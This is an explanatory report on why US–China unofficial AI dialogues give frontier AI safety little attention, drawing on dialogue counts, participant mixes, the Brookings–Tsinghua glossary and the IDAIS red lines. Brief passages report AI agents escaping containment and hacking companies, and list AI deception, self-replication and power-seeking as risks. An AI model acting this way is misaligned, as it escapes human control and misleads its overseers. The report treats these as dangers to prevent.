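# Why US–China AI dialogues give little attention to frontier AI safety, and what they leave out

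## Official talks, unofficial talks and the meaning of frontier AI safety

The United States and China lead the development of artificial intelligence, and experts from the two countries have met regularly since 2019 to discuss its dangers. A few speak for their governments, but most are former officials, professors and think-tank researchers, with a smaller number of scientists and company staff. They have talked at length about weapons, nuclear command and the meaning of technical terms, but less about severe harm from the most capable AI models, a subject specialists call frontier AI safety. In the best-known count, from Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), it was the main topic of only two of the eight AI dialogues between China and Western countries. The two governments reopened official talks on AI in 2026 and took up some of these dangers, so it is unclear how far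 the neglect persists. Its cause is also an open question.

### Three tracks

Diplomats classify talks by who takes part. Track 1 means official talks between governments. Track 2 means unofficial talks between private citizens or institutions, with no one speaking for a government. Track 1.5 talks are also unofficial, but some government officials join the outside experts.

The clearest US–China example of Track 1 is the Geneva meeting of 14 May 2024. *More Voices Would Help AI Dialogue* (Xu and Sun, 2024) describes it as the first intergovernmental dialogue on AI between the two countries. The White House National Security Council and the State Department led the American side, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, and several Chinese ministries and regulators took part in support of the Chinese delegation.

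The longest-running US–China Track 2 dialogue on AI in the public record is between the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and the Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua University in Beijing. Two private foundations fund it. Teams of national security and technology experts meet in neutral countries, and they held their ninth meeting in Munich in February 2024, according to Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*.

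Track 1.5 meetings are harder to identify, because the label depends on who attends. DefenseScoop (2024), a news site on defence technology, reported on a set of military AI talks described as Track 2. A senior official involved in them recalled a session on acceptable error rates at which "a Chinese official" proposed a safety level of 75 per cent. The Americans asked whether he would accept a one-in-four risk of an accident, and he asked in return what the loss would be, suggesting one dead American. He may have been joking. If he held a government post at the time, the session was Track 1.5 by the usual definition, even if its organisers called it Track 2. Analysts often count Track 1.5 and Track 2 dialogues together, and this ambiguity is a good reason to do so.

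### What unofficial talks are for

In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), R. David Edelman, a former US official who has taken part in the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, explained why it is useful. Officials, he said, don't have time for hundred-hour discussions or fifty-page studies of every question, but outsiders do. Outsiders can also try out ideas for overlapping policies while both governments keep "total deniability". Each government can then use some or none of the results.

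Such talks also build working relationships. The Brookings and Tsinghua teams kept meeting through a pandemic and several changes in the political climate. Edelman said the meetings were based on mutual interest rather than mutual trust. His colleague Ryan Hass, also a former official, described progress over seven years as jagged, with some meetings seeming to achieve nothing before the dialogue became much more productive. Participants who met only once would miss those later gains.

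Unofficial talks can also prepare official positions. One reason the two teams worked quietly was to give their governments the confidence to deal with each other directly. Hass called the 2024 Geneva talks "shambolic" because the delegations arrived with different expectations of the agenda, a mismatch that earlier unofficial work might have exposed. *Topics for track IIs* (Guest and Williams, 2024) adds that dialogues on severe AI risks let experts share good safety practices and lay the ground for new institutions, such as an AI counterpart to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change.

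None of this gives unofficial participants any power. Hass has met scepticism about them inside and outside government, and Edelman conceded that Track 2 participants can never claim better access than those in Track 1 and can only hope to contribute better ideas. But if officials do draw on these meetings for ideas, a danger that the experts leave off their agenda will reach the two governments later, or by some other route.

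### What counts as frontier AI safety

Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organisation, took its definition of "frontier AI" from Britain's 2023 AI Safety Summit. The term covers highly capable general-purpose models and narrow systems with dangerous abilities, such as models for bioengineering. It excludes weaker general models and low-risk narrow systems like AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go. Which systems count as frontier AI changes over time. In spring 2024, Concordia AI gave GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, as an example, but newer models have long since surpassed it.

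Frontier AI safety is the effort to prevent severe harm from such systems. It has three main concerns.

An accident is harm that nobody intended. For example, a model that helps a power company run its grid could misread conditions that its engineers never tested and black out a region. In that case, no one has attacked the grid, and the operators can still switch the model off.

Misuse is the deliberate use of AI to cause harm. Guest and Williams mention drug-discovery models, which can help chemists find medicines but can also propose new biochemical weapons. In September 2026, Kimmel, a former US diplomat, wrote in the newsletter ChinaTalk that violent extremists had used AI to plan attacks that year.

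Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop a system. Kimmel's list also includes AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little supervision) that escaped the closed environment meant to contain them and hacked other companies. The International Dialogues on AI Safety, a Track 2 series among leading scientists, has warned that loss of control could risk human extinction.

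Authors categorize these risks differently. Guest and Williams refer only to accidents and misuse, but the topics they recommend include methods to stop AI systems from seeking excessive influence, which other writers would put under loss of control.

The narrower AI topics include military AI, definitions of terms, chip exports, data rules and AI for economic development. They may be no less serious than frontier AI safety, since a mistake by an autonomous weapon could start a war, but two delegations can discuss them for years without addressing the dangers of frontier models. For example, experts could have compared definitions of the first six entries in the Brookings–Tsinghua glossary before the first chatbot went on sale, because all six concerned weapons and automation, including unmanned systems, lethality and human–machine interaction.

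These categories overlap, however. Cyberattacks are a concern in both military planning and misuse, and the same Brookings commentary that introduced the glossary urged the two governments to discuss AI systems that could help someone develop and release a dangerous pathogen. Calling a dialogue "focused on frontier safety" is therefore a judgement about which topics it mainly covers.

### One Chinese term for safety and security

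Chinese uses one word, 安全 (*ānquán*), for both "safety" and "security", so the standard phrase 人工智能安全 can mean AI safety, AI security or both. Concordia AI describes safety as protection against the broadly harmful consequences of AI systems, and security as protection of the systems themselves against attack. Security in this sense includes guarding a model's data, its physical facilities and its weights, the numbers that hold what the model has learned. Where a Chinese text is ambiguous, Concordia AI translates the phrase as "AI safety/security".

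Two delegations can thus endorse cooperation on 人工智能安全 while believing they have agreed to different things. The Americans might expect joint work on tests for whether a model helps to make biological weapons, while their Chinese counterparts might be thinking of data protection or the content that chatbots produce. China's first national standard on the 安全 of generative AI, from February 2024, illustrates the difference, since most of it concerns content. For instance, developers must check at least 4,000 samples of their training data, and 96 per cent must comply. The standard mentions deception, self-replication and help with biological or chemical weapons as long-term risks, but it contains no concrete measures against them.

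Kimmel saw the problem as partly political. When President Xi Jinping called in July 2026 for AI that is "secure and controllable", he could have meant protecting users, or protecting China's own technology industry and national security against foreign threats.

Accounts of Xi's meeting with President Donald Trump in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 suggest that translation is only part of the difficulty. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), the Chinese state news agency's account edited for English readers, reports that Xi asked both countries to guard against AI's "security risks" and to keep AI under human control at all times. *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (AsiaOne, 2026) gives Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's description of an agreement that humans should take part in military decisions.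 "Human control" fits both accounts, but it could mean that people can shut down any advanced model or only that an officer approves a strike.

The two governments use different names for the official channel. In September 2026, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", while the Chinese State Council confirmed an "AI Dialogue" in otherwise almost identical words. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) reproduces both statements. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House said both sides had agreed to use the new term. Researchers normally use "superintelligence" to mean a future system far beyond human ability, but the Trump administration uses it for AI in general, so the American name is not evidence that the talks focus on frontier AI.

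The ambiguity has some advantages. Cyberattacks and weapons built with the help of frontier models are both safety and security problems, which gives the two sides common ground. A broad term can also draw people into talks they would avoid if the term were more precise. Tsinghua CISS, the Chinese partner in the Brookings dialogue, wrote in 2026 of "AI safety and security" as a single issue on which the countries were beginning to converge. But the ambiguity causes difficulty later, when someone has to decide what the agreed wording requires.

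### A short chronology

- 2019: Brookings and Tsinghua begin their Track 2 dialogue on AI and national security.
- 15 November 2023: Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping endorse official talks on AI.
- 14 May 2024: American and Chinese officials hold the first such talks, in Geneva.
- November 2024: Biden and Xi state that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.
- May 2026: Trump and Xi meet in Beijing and agree to resume official talks on AI.
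- 25 September 2026: After Xi's visit to Washington, the White House announces an official dialogue on AI, under the name "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", and a channel for warnings of AI incidents.

The official track was quiet for a long time after November 2024. In 2025 the newsletter AI Safety in China said that progress in the government dialogue "may have stalled". Unofficial meetings continued during this period.

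### Six candidate explanations

Participants and researchers have suggested, or at least implied, six reasons why frontier safety has had so small a share of the agenda.

1. **Who attends.** Foreign policy and military specialists fill most of the seats, as Xu and Sun observed, and people tend to raise the subjects they know.
2. **Inherited agendas.** Some series began before large language models, the technology behind today's chatbots, became prominent, and their organisers kept the topics they had started with.
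3. **Secrecy between rivals.** Detailed talk about advanced models could help the other side to build more dangerous systems or, as Guest and Williams also warn, reveal how capable one's own systems are.
4. **Linkage to chips and other grievances.** Quarrels over US export controls, Taiwan and other matters take over meetings or stop them altogether.
5. **Different priorities.** The two countries want different things from the talks: Geopolitechs found that Chinese officials treated the earlier round largely as a way to steady the whole relationship, and American officials as a specialised channel for managing risk.
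6. **A preference for agreement.** Organisers choose topics on which they expect to reach a common position, much as Kimmel advises the two governments to take "the most tractable areas first".

Several of these explanations could hold at once, but they lead to different expectations. If the choice of participants is decisive, dialogues that include scientists and company staff should spend more time on frontier risks than dialogues among strategists. If agendas are inherited, older series should differ from those founded after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 in how much attention they give frontier risks. If secrecy is the obstacle, participants should avoid technical detail but still be free to compare regulations or company safety practices. Guest and Williams thought such comparisons were unlikely to leak anything sensitive.

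If linkage is the cause, talks should sour or stop when other disputes flare up. China suspended military and climate dialogues after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in 2022, one of many such cases. The Shenzhen summit fits less well. The US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips on the Monday, AsiaOne reported, but the two presidents still discussed AI on the Thursday. If the two sides' priorities differ, the difference should show in expert polls and in what each government chooses to announce. If participants favour agreement, agendas should be full of subjects they consider easy, including some they do not consider especially important.

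## Counts of the dialogues and of who attends them

The view that American and Chinese experts neglect frontier safety rests largely on research by one organisation, Concordia AI. Its staff built a database of unofficial AI dialogues, from which they counted two frontier safety dialogues out of eight. Concordia AI published the count in *The State of AI Safety in China* on 14 May 2024, the day officials from the two countries met in Geneva.

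Three weeks later, Xu and Sun called for more scientists in the dialogues and listed a Concordia AI study of the dialogues among their resources. In September 2026, Kimmel used Concordia AI's newer total of twelve dialogues. Because these writers relied on Concordia AI's research, their agreement with it is weak evidence that it counted correctly.

### How Concordia AI counted

Concordia AI counted only Track 1.5 and Track 2 dialogues that focused on AI, had taken place since 2022, and included people from China and at least one Western country. It excluded official talks and general US–China dialogues that gave AI a session or two. It seems to have counted each series once, however often the series met. For example, it counted the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) as one dialogue, though IDAIS had already met twice.

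IDAIS was one of the two frontier dialogues. The scientists Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin were among those who convened its meetings in October 2023 and March 2024. *The State of AI Safety in China* does not name the other dialogue, so readers cannot judge from the report alone whether it should count as a frontier dialogue.

In Concordia AI's report, "frontier safety" covers only non-military risks, so it excludes lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human operator. It also excludes the security of AI systems themselves, including the protection of model weights from theft. It does include the use of AI for cyberattacks or for biological and chemical weapons, and the ability of models to withstand inputs designed to make them misbehave.

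If Concordia AI applied the same scope to the dialogues, a series on autonomous weapons would be among the eight but not the two. That is reasonable, since experts can discuss such weapons without mentioning general-purpose models. Excluding the protection of model weights is harder to defend. Anyone who steals the weights of a dangerous model can run it without the developer's safeguards, so a meeting about preventing theft also concerns misuse. According to Concordia AI's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, Treasury Secretary Bessent said in May 2026 that the new official talks would aim to stop powerful models from spreading to non-state actors. Some of that work would fall outside the scope Concordia AI chose in 2024.

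### What the percentages mean

Frontier AI safety was the main subject of two of the eight dialogues, or 25 per cent, but with so few dialogues, each judgement has a large effect. The share would fall to 12.5 per cent if one of those two was mainly about something else, and rise to 37.5 per cent if one of the other six belonged in the frontier group. Adding one omitted dialogue would have a slightly smaller effect, changing the share to 22 or 33 per cent depending on its subject. The broad finding is more secure than the percentage, because frontier safety would be the main subject of most of the eight only if Concordia AI had misjudged at least three of the other six.

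Concordia AI also compared its two frontier dialogues with the total number of unofficial dialogues, which it put at more than 40 "just between the US and China". That would make the frontier share less than 5 per cent, but the two counts cover different sets of dialogues. The two frontier dialogues come from a list of talks between China and any Western country, while the 40 are all between China and the United States. If one of the two had no American participants, the US–China share would be less than 2.5 per cent.

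The 5 per cent figure is also a poor measure of neglect, because nobody would expect a dialogue on trade or military relations to spend its time on AI models. The 25 per cent figure is more informative because it concerns people who had already decided to talk about AI.

Whether a quarter is low depends on the comparison. In *AI Safety in China* (2025), Concordia AI counted forums at large Chinese technology conferences. Safety and governance were the subject of 15 of the 107 forums (14 per cent) at the 2024 World AI Conference in Shanghai, up from 10 of 133 in 2023. At the 2024 Zhongguancun Forum in Beijing, none of the seven AI forums focused on them. A quarter is high by this standard, especially since "safety and governance" is a broader category than frontier safety. But it still seems low for a dialogue, because rivals usually set up dialogues to manage dangers, whereas companies go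 to such conferences mainly to promote their products.

Concordia AI works to promote AI safety, so it is not a neutral observer and has an obvious reason to point out that others are neglecting the subject. Its founder, Brian Tse, said in The Cognitive Revolution's *Chinese AI*, a podcast interview from October 2025, that its mission from the first day had been to advance global AI safety and governance. It helps write Chinese safety standards, works with AI companies on their safety practices, and convenes its own international forums.

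Concordia AI's interest probably matters little for the total of eight. Its contacts in both countries make it more likely than most outsiders to hear of a new series, and others can check its list against public announcements. Its interest matters more for judging which dialogues "focused" on frontier safety, because a strict reading of that word makes the gap look larger. The count is safest to use as evidence that frontier safety was a minority subject in early 2024, without relying much on the exact share.

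### Meetings behind the numbers

Some dialogues are secret, or nearly so. Even the Brookings and Tsinghua teams, whose dialogue is among the better known, worked quietly. Organisers who have never published anything may not appear in any database. It is hard to say which way these omissions bias the share, because military experts and company staff both have good reasons for secrecy. Company staff might worry about revealing trade secrets or being seen with a foreign competitor.

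A count of series also does not show how often each one meets. The two best-documented series are IDAIS, which had met twice by March 2024, and the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, which had met nine times. Frontier safety was the main subject of one of the two series, but of only two of the 11 meetings, or 18 per cent. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026) lists five IDAIS sessions, in Ditchley Park, Beijing, Venice, Shanghai and London. It gives 12 rounds for Brookings–Tsinghua, but CISS, which co-hosts that dialogue, gives 14. Using the CISS figure, frontier safety was the main subject of five of the 19 meetings held by 2026, or 26 per cent.

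These sums are only illustrative. They include Brookings–Tsinghua meetings from before 2022, when Concordia AI's count begins, and they treat every round of that dialogue as unrelated to frontier safety. But the Brookings and Tsinghua teams also explore emerging issues, which could well include severe misuse. Only a count of sessions by topic would show how much attention frontier safety gets, and most organisers do not publish enough detail to make one.

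The rank of the participants matters too. In November 2023, half a dozen retired American officers met retired Chinese officers of similar rank in Beijing. The Americans included Curtis Scaparrotti, a former NATO commander, and Michael Rogers, a former director of the National Security Agency. The Wire China (2024) reported that Pentagon and White House officials had asked them to sound out the Chinese side a week before Biden and Xi were due to meet. One such conversation could have more influence than several academic workshops, but it would count no more than any one of them in a list of dialogue series.

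Frontier risks can also come up in talks too broad to count as AI dialogues. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2025) came out of the eighth meeting of a series on digital trade, technology and related policy. A general Track 1.5 dialogue, set up in 2023, held its third meeting in Beijing in August 2026. MLex's *China-US Track 1.5 dialogue explores AI, trade cooperation* (2026) reports that the delegates planned to discuss cooperation on AI alongside political trust and trade. Neither series would count as AI-focused, even if its members discussed loss of control.

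The count also excludes single visits. Two weeks before the Beijing summit of May 2026, three American policy specialists went to China to discuss AI. In *Ahead of Beijing*, Kelly, Beall and Elmgren (2026) say they travelled as researchers and policy practitioners, not government representatives, and "made the American case" on loss of control. Few unofficial contacts have dealt so directly with a frontier risk, but the visit will not add to the number of dialogues unless it leads to a regular series.

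### From eight dialogues to twelve

The number of dialogues has grown since 2024. *Promising Topics for US–China Dialogues on AI Safety and Governance*, published in January 2025, already mentions an increase in Track 2 dialogues, and Kimmel cites Concordia AI's total of twelve. That figure probably comes from the research for Concordia AI's annual report on Chinese AI safety, the 2026 edition of which came out in July.

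Kimmel does not list the twelve or say how many are mainly about frontier safety. Kimmel writes that unofficial dialogues "have surfaced critical AI safety risks" and then that Concordia AI counts twelve "such" Track IIs between China and the West, which could mean twelve AI dialogues of any kind or twelve that dealt with AI safety. Growth from eight AI dialogues to twelve in 28 months is much easier to believe than growth from two dialogues mainly about frontier safety to twelve, which would mean that the topic was no longer neglected.

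If the twelve are AI dialogues of all kinds and include the original eight, four would be new, and the share would depend on how many of those four are mainly about frontier safety.

| New dialogues mainly on frontier safety | Frontier dialogues in total | Share of twelve |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 17% |
| One | 3 | 25% |
| Two | 4 | 33% |
| Three | 5 | 42% |
| All four | 6 | 50% |

On these assumptions, frontier safety can be the main subject of most dialogues only if some older series have changed focus. If Concordia AI counts only dialogues that are still active, more than four could be new, which would raise the upper limit.

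Several dialogues in public records could be the ones added to the original eight. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit that works on nuclear and biological dangers, launched an AI-Bio Forum in April 2024, just before Concordia AI published its count. The forum was probably not among the original eight, because Concordia AI later described it as helping to fill a gap that its study of the dialogues had noted. Tsinghua's CISS and the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue, a mediation organisation, held four meetings between Chinese and European experts in 2024 and 2025. CISS's *China–Europe Track II Dialogue on the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) summarises them under the heading of international security.

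In April 2025, CISS also held an online dialogue with the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank. Its two themes were US–China cooperation and competition on AI, and the spread of AI in developing countries (CISS, 2025). In March 2026, researchers from the Safe AI Forum, the American organisation that convenes IDAIS, met Chinese scholars at Fudan University in Shanghai. According to China Focus, they compared the two countries' rules for frontier AI and discussed international coordination.

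Concordia AI may not count all four. The Carnegie event was called the "2025 China-U.S. Track II Dialogue", so it may belong to a general series whose theme that year was AI, and the Fudan meeting may have been a single workshop. If these four are the additions, the AI-Bio Forum and the Fudan meeting would fit the frontier category and the other two would not, making the frontier share 33 per cent. If a series on a narrower topic replaced the Fudan meeting, the share would still be 25 per cent.

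It therefore seems most reasonable to estimate that between a quarter and a third of AI dialogues in 2026 are frontier dialogues. That would be one or two more than in 2024, a real gain for a field this small, but most AI dialogues would still be mainly about something else.

### Who takes part

Concordia AI also found, in *The State of AI Safety in China*, that participants were mainly foreign policy and military experts, with fewer academic scientists, company representatives, and specialists from neighbouring fields such as biosecurity and cybersecurity. It gave no percentages, so the size of the imbalance is unclear.

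The missing expertise matters most when a discussion becomes specific. A former diplomat can explain why terrorists with a biological weapon would threaten both countries, but judging whether a model makes such an attack easier requires knowing which steps amateurs usually fail at and whether the model's answers help with them. Without that knowledge, two delegations can agree that the danger is serious but can say little more about it.

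Scattered reports support this picture. DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* (2024) describes the participants in one dialogue series as influential experts with close government ties. Governments have made similar choices. Sheehan writes in *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?* that the North America department of China's foreign ministry led the Chinese delegation in Geneva, although the science ministry also took part. In 2026, Kimmel still thought much of the key expertise in both countries lay outside policy circles, in AI companies, universities and safety organisations.

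But industry has taken part. Tsinghua CISS mentions industry experts with "extensive experience" of Track 2 dialogues. Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* (May 2026), written by a participant in some of these exchanges, says that companies kept talking while official dialogue stalled.

A participant's job title can also mislead, particularly on the Chinese side. Tse told The Cognitive Revolution that China's technology and policy communities are closely intertwined, but that he saw a large cultural gap between Silicon Valley and Washington. A Chinese computer scientist at one of these meetings may also advise officials. China Focus says that the IDAIS researchers, from both countries, are the same people who advise their governments on AI. If so, dividing participants into scientists and policy experts understates how much the two groups overlap.

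### Whether the guests set the agenda

Xu and Sun argued that the imbalance in attendance can narrow the agenda to geopolitics and national security, at the expense of technical questions. The contrast between the best-known series seems to support this. IDAIS, which scientists convened, deals with frontier risks. The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, in which national security experts are prominent, began with military questions.

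The contrast is weaker evidence than it appears, because organisers choose both the subject and the guests. In the month that IDAIS first met, some of its conveners published a joint paper on managing AI risks. They were evidently already worried about these risks, so they would have had little reason to invite mostly retired generals.

The same month, Guest, Aird and Heide (2023), in *International AI safety dialogues*, recommended practices for organising AI safety meetings that help reduce large-scale risks from advanced AI. Heide later co-founded the Safe AI Forum, according to China Focus. Organisers like these choose participants to suit the meeting's purpose.

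The digital economy dialogue is a useful test because it includes the kind of participants Xu and Sun wanted to add. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations says the October 2025 delegations included former officials and experts from industry, academia and think tanks. They discussed the digital economy, including semiconductors. Company staff might know a great deal about frontier models, but they will not necessarily discuss the dangers at a meeting someone else has called to discuss trade and technology policy. Xu and Sun's examples of what scientists could work on together were algorithmic bias and deepfakes, neither of which is a typical frontier risk.

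There is also evidence that foreign policy experts can raise frontier risks without prompting from scientists. Concordia AI collected Chinese commentary from around the time of Trump's visit in May 2026. Xiao Qian, the deputy director of CISS, wrote that AI could increase the ability of non-state actors to carry out cyber and biological attacks. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University listed loss of control among subjects for cooperation. The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a prominent foreign policy think tank, warned that loss of control could cause nuclear, biological and financial crises.

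Sun Chenghao illustrates this especially well because he co-wrote the 2024 article and belonged to CISS in both 2024 and 2026. In 2024, he and Xu gave bias and deepfakes as examples of safety research. By May 2026, he was listing loss of control over AI agents and misuse by terrorists alongside deepfakes. The technology and public discussion of it had changed in that time, while his profession had stayed the same.

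This evidence is limited because Concordia AI chose which commentators to quote, and because an expert who writes about loss of control may still spend a dialogue discussing nuclear command. Even so, unfamiliarity with frontier risks is unlikely to be why foreign policy experts leave them off the agenda. A shortage of scientists probably limits how deeply a dialogue can discuss such a risk more than it keeps the risk off the agenda. The organisers' purpose seems to influence the choice of subject more than the shortage does, and guests then reinforce that influence by suggesting topics and colleagues for the next meeting.

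Some dialogues have since added topics or participants. INHR, which runs its own series of AI dialogues, added biology in 2024. Concordia AI says that this series and the AI-Bio Forum held the first discussions between China and the West on how AI and biological security interact. Concordia AI does not say whether INHR chose the topic and then looked for biologists, or whether existing participants proposed it. Several Chinese company representatives and senior policy experts joined the scientists at the second IDAIS meeting, in March 2024, but its main subject remained frontier safety.

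## Agendas and published results: what the dialogues discuss instead

Most dialogues meet in private, so the best guide to their agendas is what their members publish afterwards. This guide is imperfect because participants tend to publish what they agree on and may publish nothing about a subject they discussed at length. Still, the Brookings and Tsinghua teams have published enough since 2024 to show what they thought worth writing down and how that changed.

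### Brookings and Tsinghua on military AI

When the two teams began in October 2019, they wanted, according to Brookings, to understand how each country decides to use AI in its national security systems and to see whether they could agree on limits. ChatGPT came out three years later, and few diplomats in 2019 had any reason to worry about general-purpose models.

By April 2024, the teams had agreed that weapons using AI should comply with international law, especially the principles of distinction (attacking only military targets) and proportionality (avoiding civilian harm that is excessive relative to the military gain). They also agreed that people should oversee or control such weapons, and that a human must make the final decision to use nuclear weapons.

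The dialogue was still like this in January 2025, when members of the two teams discussed it at a public event opened by Colin Kahl, a former US under secretary of defense for policy (Brookings 2025). Brookings' event notice, *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations*, lists human control over nuclear decisions and a glossary of AI terms among the dialogue's significant contributions. Members of both delegations also wrote *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, a collection of essays that begins with Sisson's.

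Unofficial military talks can be practical. China-US Focus' *China and the United States Begin Official AI Dialogue* (2024) reports that experts from the two countries had clarified terms, reviewed case studies and simulated conflicts involving AI. It describes the simulations as especially valuable and predicts that the most productive talks on military AI will remain unofficial.

The glossary is the dialogue's most detailed product. American and Chinese experts wrote separate definitions so that each side could see what the other meant by a term. Brookings first published the American version, *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms*, on 30 August 2024. Most of its early entries concern weapons, unmanned vehicles, command and the selection of targets. Its definition of AI comes from a 2018 Pentagon strategy.

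The glossary's technology section covers machine learning, deep learning and neural networks but has no entry for large language models, although ChatGPT had been available for 21 months when the glossary came out. China Focus praises the glossary for defining "frontier model" precisely, but the American version does not contain that term either. These gaps are good evidence that older dialogues inherited their agendas, because a group that started in 2024 would be unlikely to leave such a widely discussed technology out of a list of AI terms.

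### A turn towards severe risks

The first clear change came at the twelfth round, in Munich on 13 and 14 February 2025. The teams proposed 20 terms related to AI risks, and each side defined nine of them, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025). Brookings added nine terms to the American glossary the following month and one more in January 2026.

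These additions appear to be the last ten entries in the glossary. Five concern extreme harm or the control of AI systems: catastrophic risk, existential risk, AI controllability, AI governability and loss of control. The other five cover traditional security subjects: intentional escalation, unintentional escalation, military crises that get out of control because of AI, strategic stability and dual-use technology.

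The American experts define loss of control as a situation in which humans cannot direct or oversee an AI system. They list misalignment (a system pursuing goals its developers did not intend), deception, self-improvement and self-replication among the possible causes. Any scientist in IDAIS would recognise this description, but it is only one sentence long and contains no proposal for what the two countries should do.

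The experts define a catastrophic risk as an event that would permanently harm at least 20 per cent of a nation's population, or immediately make at least half of its infrastructure or liveable environment unusable. Twenty per cent is about 68 million people in the United States and 280 million in China. This threshold is so high that a pathogen that killed a million Americans would not meet it on deaths alone. The experts apply the same percentages to the whole world to define existential risk, which is a weaker standard than the usual one of human extinction or a collapse without recovery. An American delegate who used either term in this sense could easily confuse an AI safety researcher.

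A year later, in February 2026, CISS met separately with Brookings and the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue in Munich. Misuse of AI by non-state actors was an important topic at both meetings, according to Lu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) in *非国家行为体滥用人工智能及其对国际安全的影响*, a Chinese collection on the subject.

Members of the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue also published essays on the subject in English. In the main one, Chan, in *AI risks from non-state actors*, built on remarks that Kahl had made at the latest round. He lists seven kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, deepfakes and autonomous drones, and makes three proposals:

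- The two countries could agree on common safety guidelines, including limits on what models will produce about cyberattacks and chemical or biological weapons. Otherwise, a terrorist whom an American model refuses to help could try a Chinese one, or the reverse.
- They could share information about people who have tried to misuse models, such as the prompts they used and what they seemed to want.
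- They could set up emergency channels. If a criminal group attacked one country and disguised the attack as the other's work, officials could use the channel to establish what had happened before anyone retaliated.

As evidence of the danger in the first proposal, *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) cites an evaluation in which the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 refused requests for help with biological weapons less reliably than American models did.

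MacCarthy and Schonander describe the essays as a report on a "common understanding" of these risks, which slightly overstates the agreement. The contributors wrote as individuals, and they agree that the danger is serious but differ over what to do. Qi Haotian, a Chinese participant, supports safeguards on AI answers about chemistry and biology but does not want restrictions to hold back poorer countries. Zheng Lefeng, also from China, doubts that two countries can contain such a widely available technology and wants to involve the United Nations. Michael O'Hanlon of Brookings thinks Chan's measures will work only if the major powers stop using advanced technologies against one another. He ends his essay, which is about terrorists and pathogens, by calling for a settlement between China and Taiwan.

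By June 2026, the Chinese team's interests were broader still. *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) contains five essays drawing on the dialogue, two on cooperation and the others on artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual work), military AI and disinformation. Xiao Qian wrote that Track 2 dialogues now cover loss of control as well as cyber and biological risks. She was describing such dialogues in general, so her remark does not show how much time her own spent on loss of control.

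Xiao (2026) makes more specific proposals for the official talks in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*. She suggests that the governments discuss misuse, malfunctions of frontier systems, and wider social effects, such as those on children and employment. Malfunctions would include evaluation methods, testing before release and the reporting of incidents. These proposals are much closer to a frontier safety agenda than anything the dialogue published in its first five years.

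The change was real, but it came late. Before the twelfth round, the organisers' closest public approach to frontier safety was their April 2024 advice to the two governments about pathogens and cyberattacks on infrastructure. Since then, they have done much more on misuse than on loss of control.

### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

The scientists in IDAIS started with the risks that the Brookings and Tsinghua teams took up later. They come from several countries, including Britain, Canada and Singapore, so IDAIS is only partly a US–China dialogue. They have signed a statement at the end of each of their five meetings.

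They first met at Ditchley Park, near Oxford. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, dates the meeting to 18–20 October 2023. According to *Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety* (2023), the research organisation FAR.AI ran it with the Ditchley Foundation and the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley. Besides the four conveners, the signatories included Ed Felten of Princeton and Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences.

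The scientists' best-known demand was that leading developers devote at least a third of their AI research and development spending to safety. Their statement, which appears in CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*, also calls for government agencies to fund academic and non-profit work on safety and governance in at least the same proportion. The target for developers is hard to enforce, since a company could meet much of it by relabelling ordinary reliability work as safety research.

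The second meeting, in Beijing on 10–11 March 2024, produced the series' most concrete demands. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, signed the statement, as did Xue Lan, a governance scholar at Tsinghua, and staff from the Chinese companies Zhipu AI and ByteDance. They proposed five "red lines". According to IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world* and the wording quoted by Silicon UK, no AI system should:

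- copy or improve itself autonomously;
- unduly increase its own power and influence;
- substantially help people to design weapons of mass destruction, or to violate the conventions on biological and chemical weapons;
- autonomously carry out cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm;
- mislead its creators about how likely it is to cross one of the other lines.

IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* would require developers to show through experiments, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs that their systems would not cross the red lines. It also repeats the call for one third of research budgets to go to safety. According to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, the signatories presented the red lines on the second day of the meeting to Chinese officials and chief executives, including Kai-Fu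 Lee of 01.AI.

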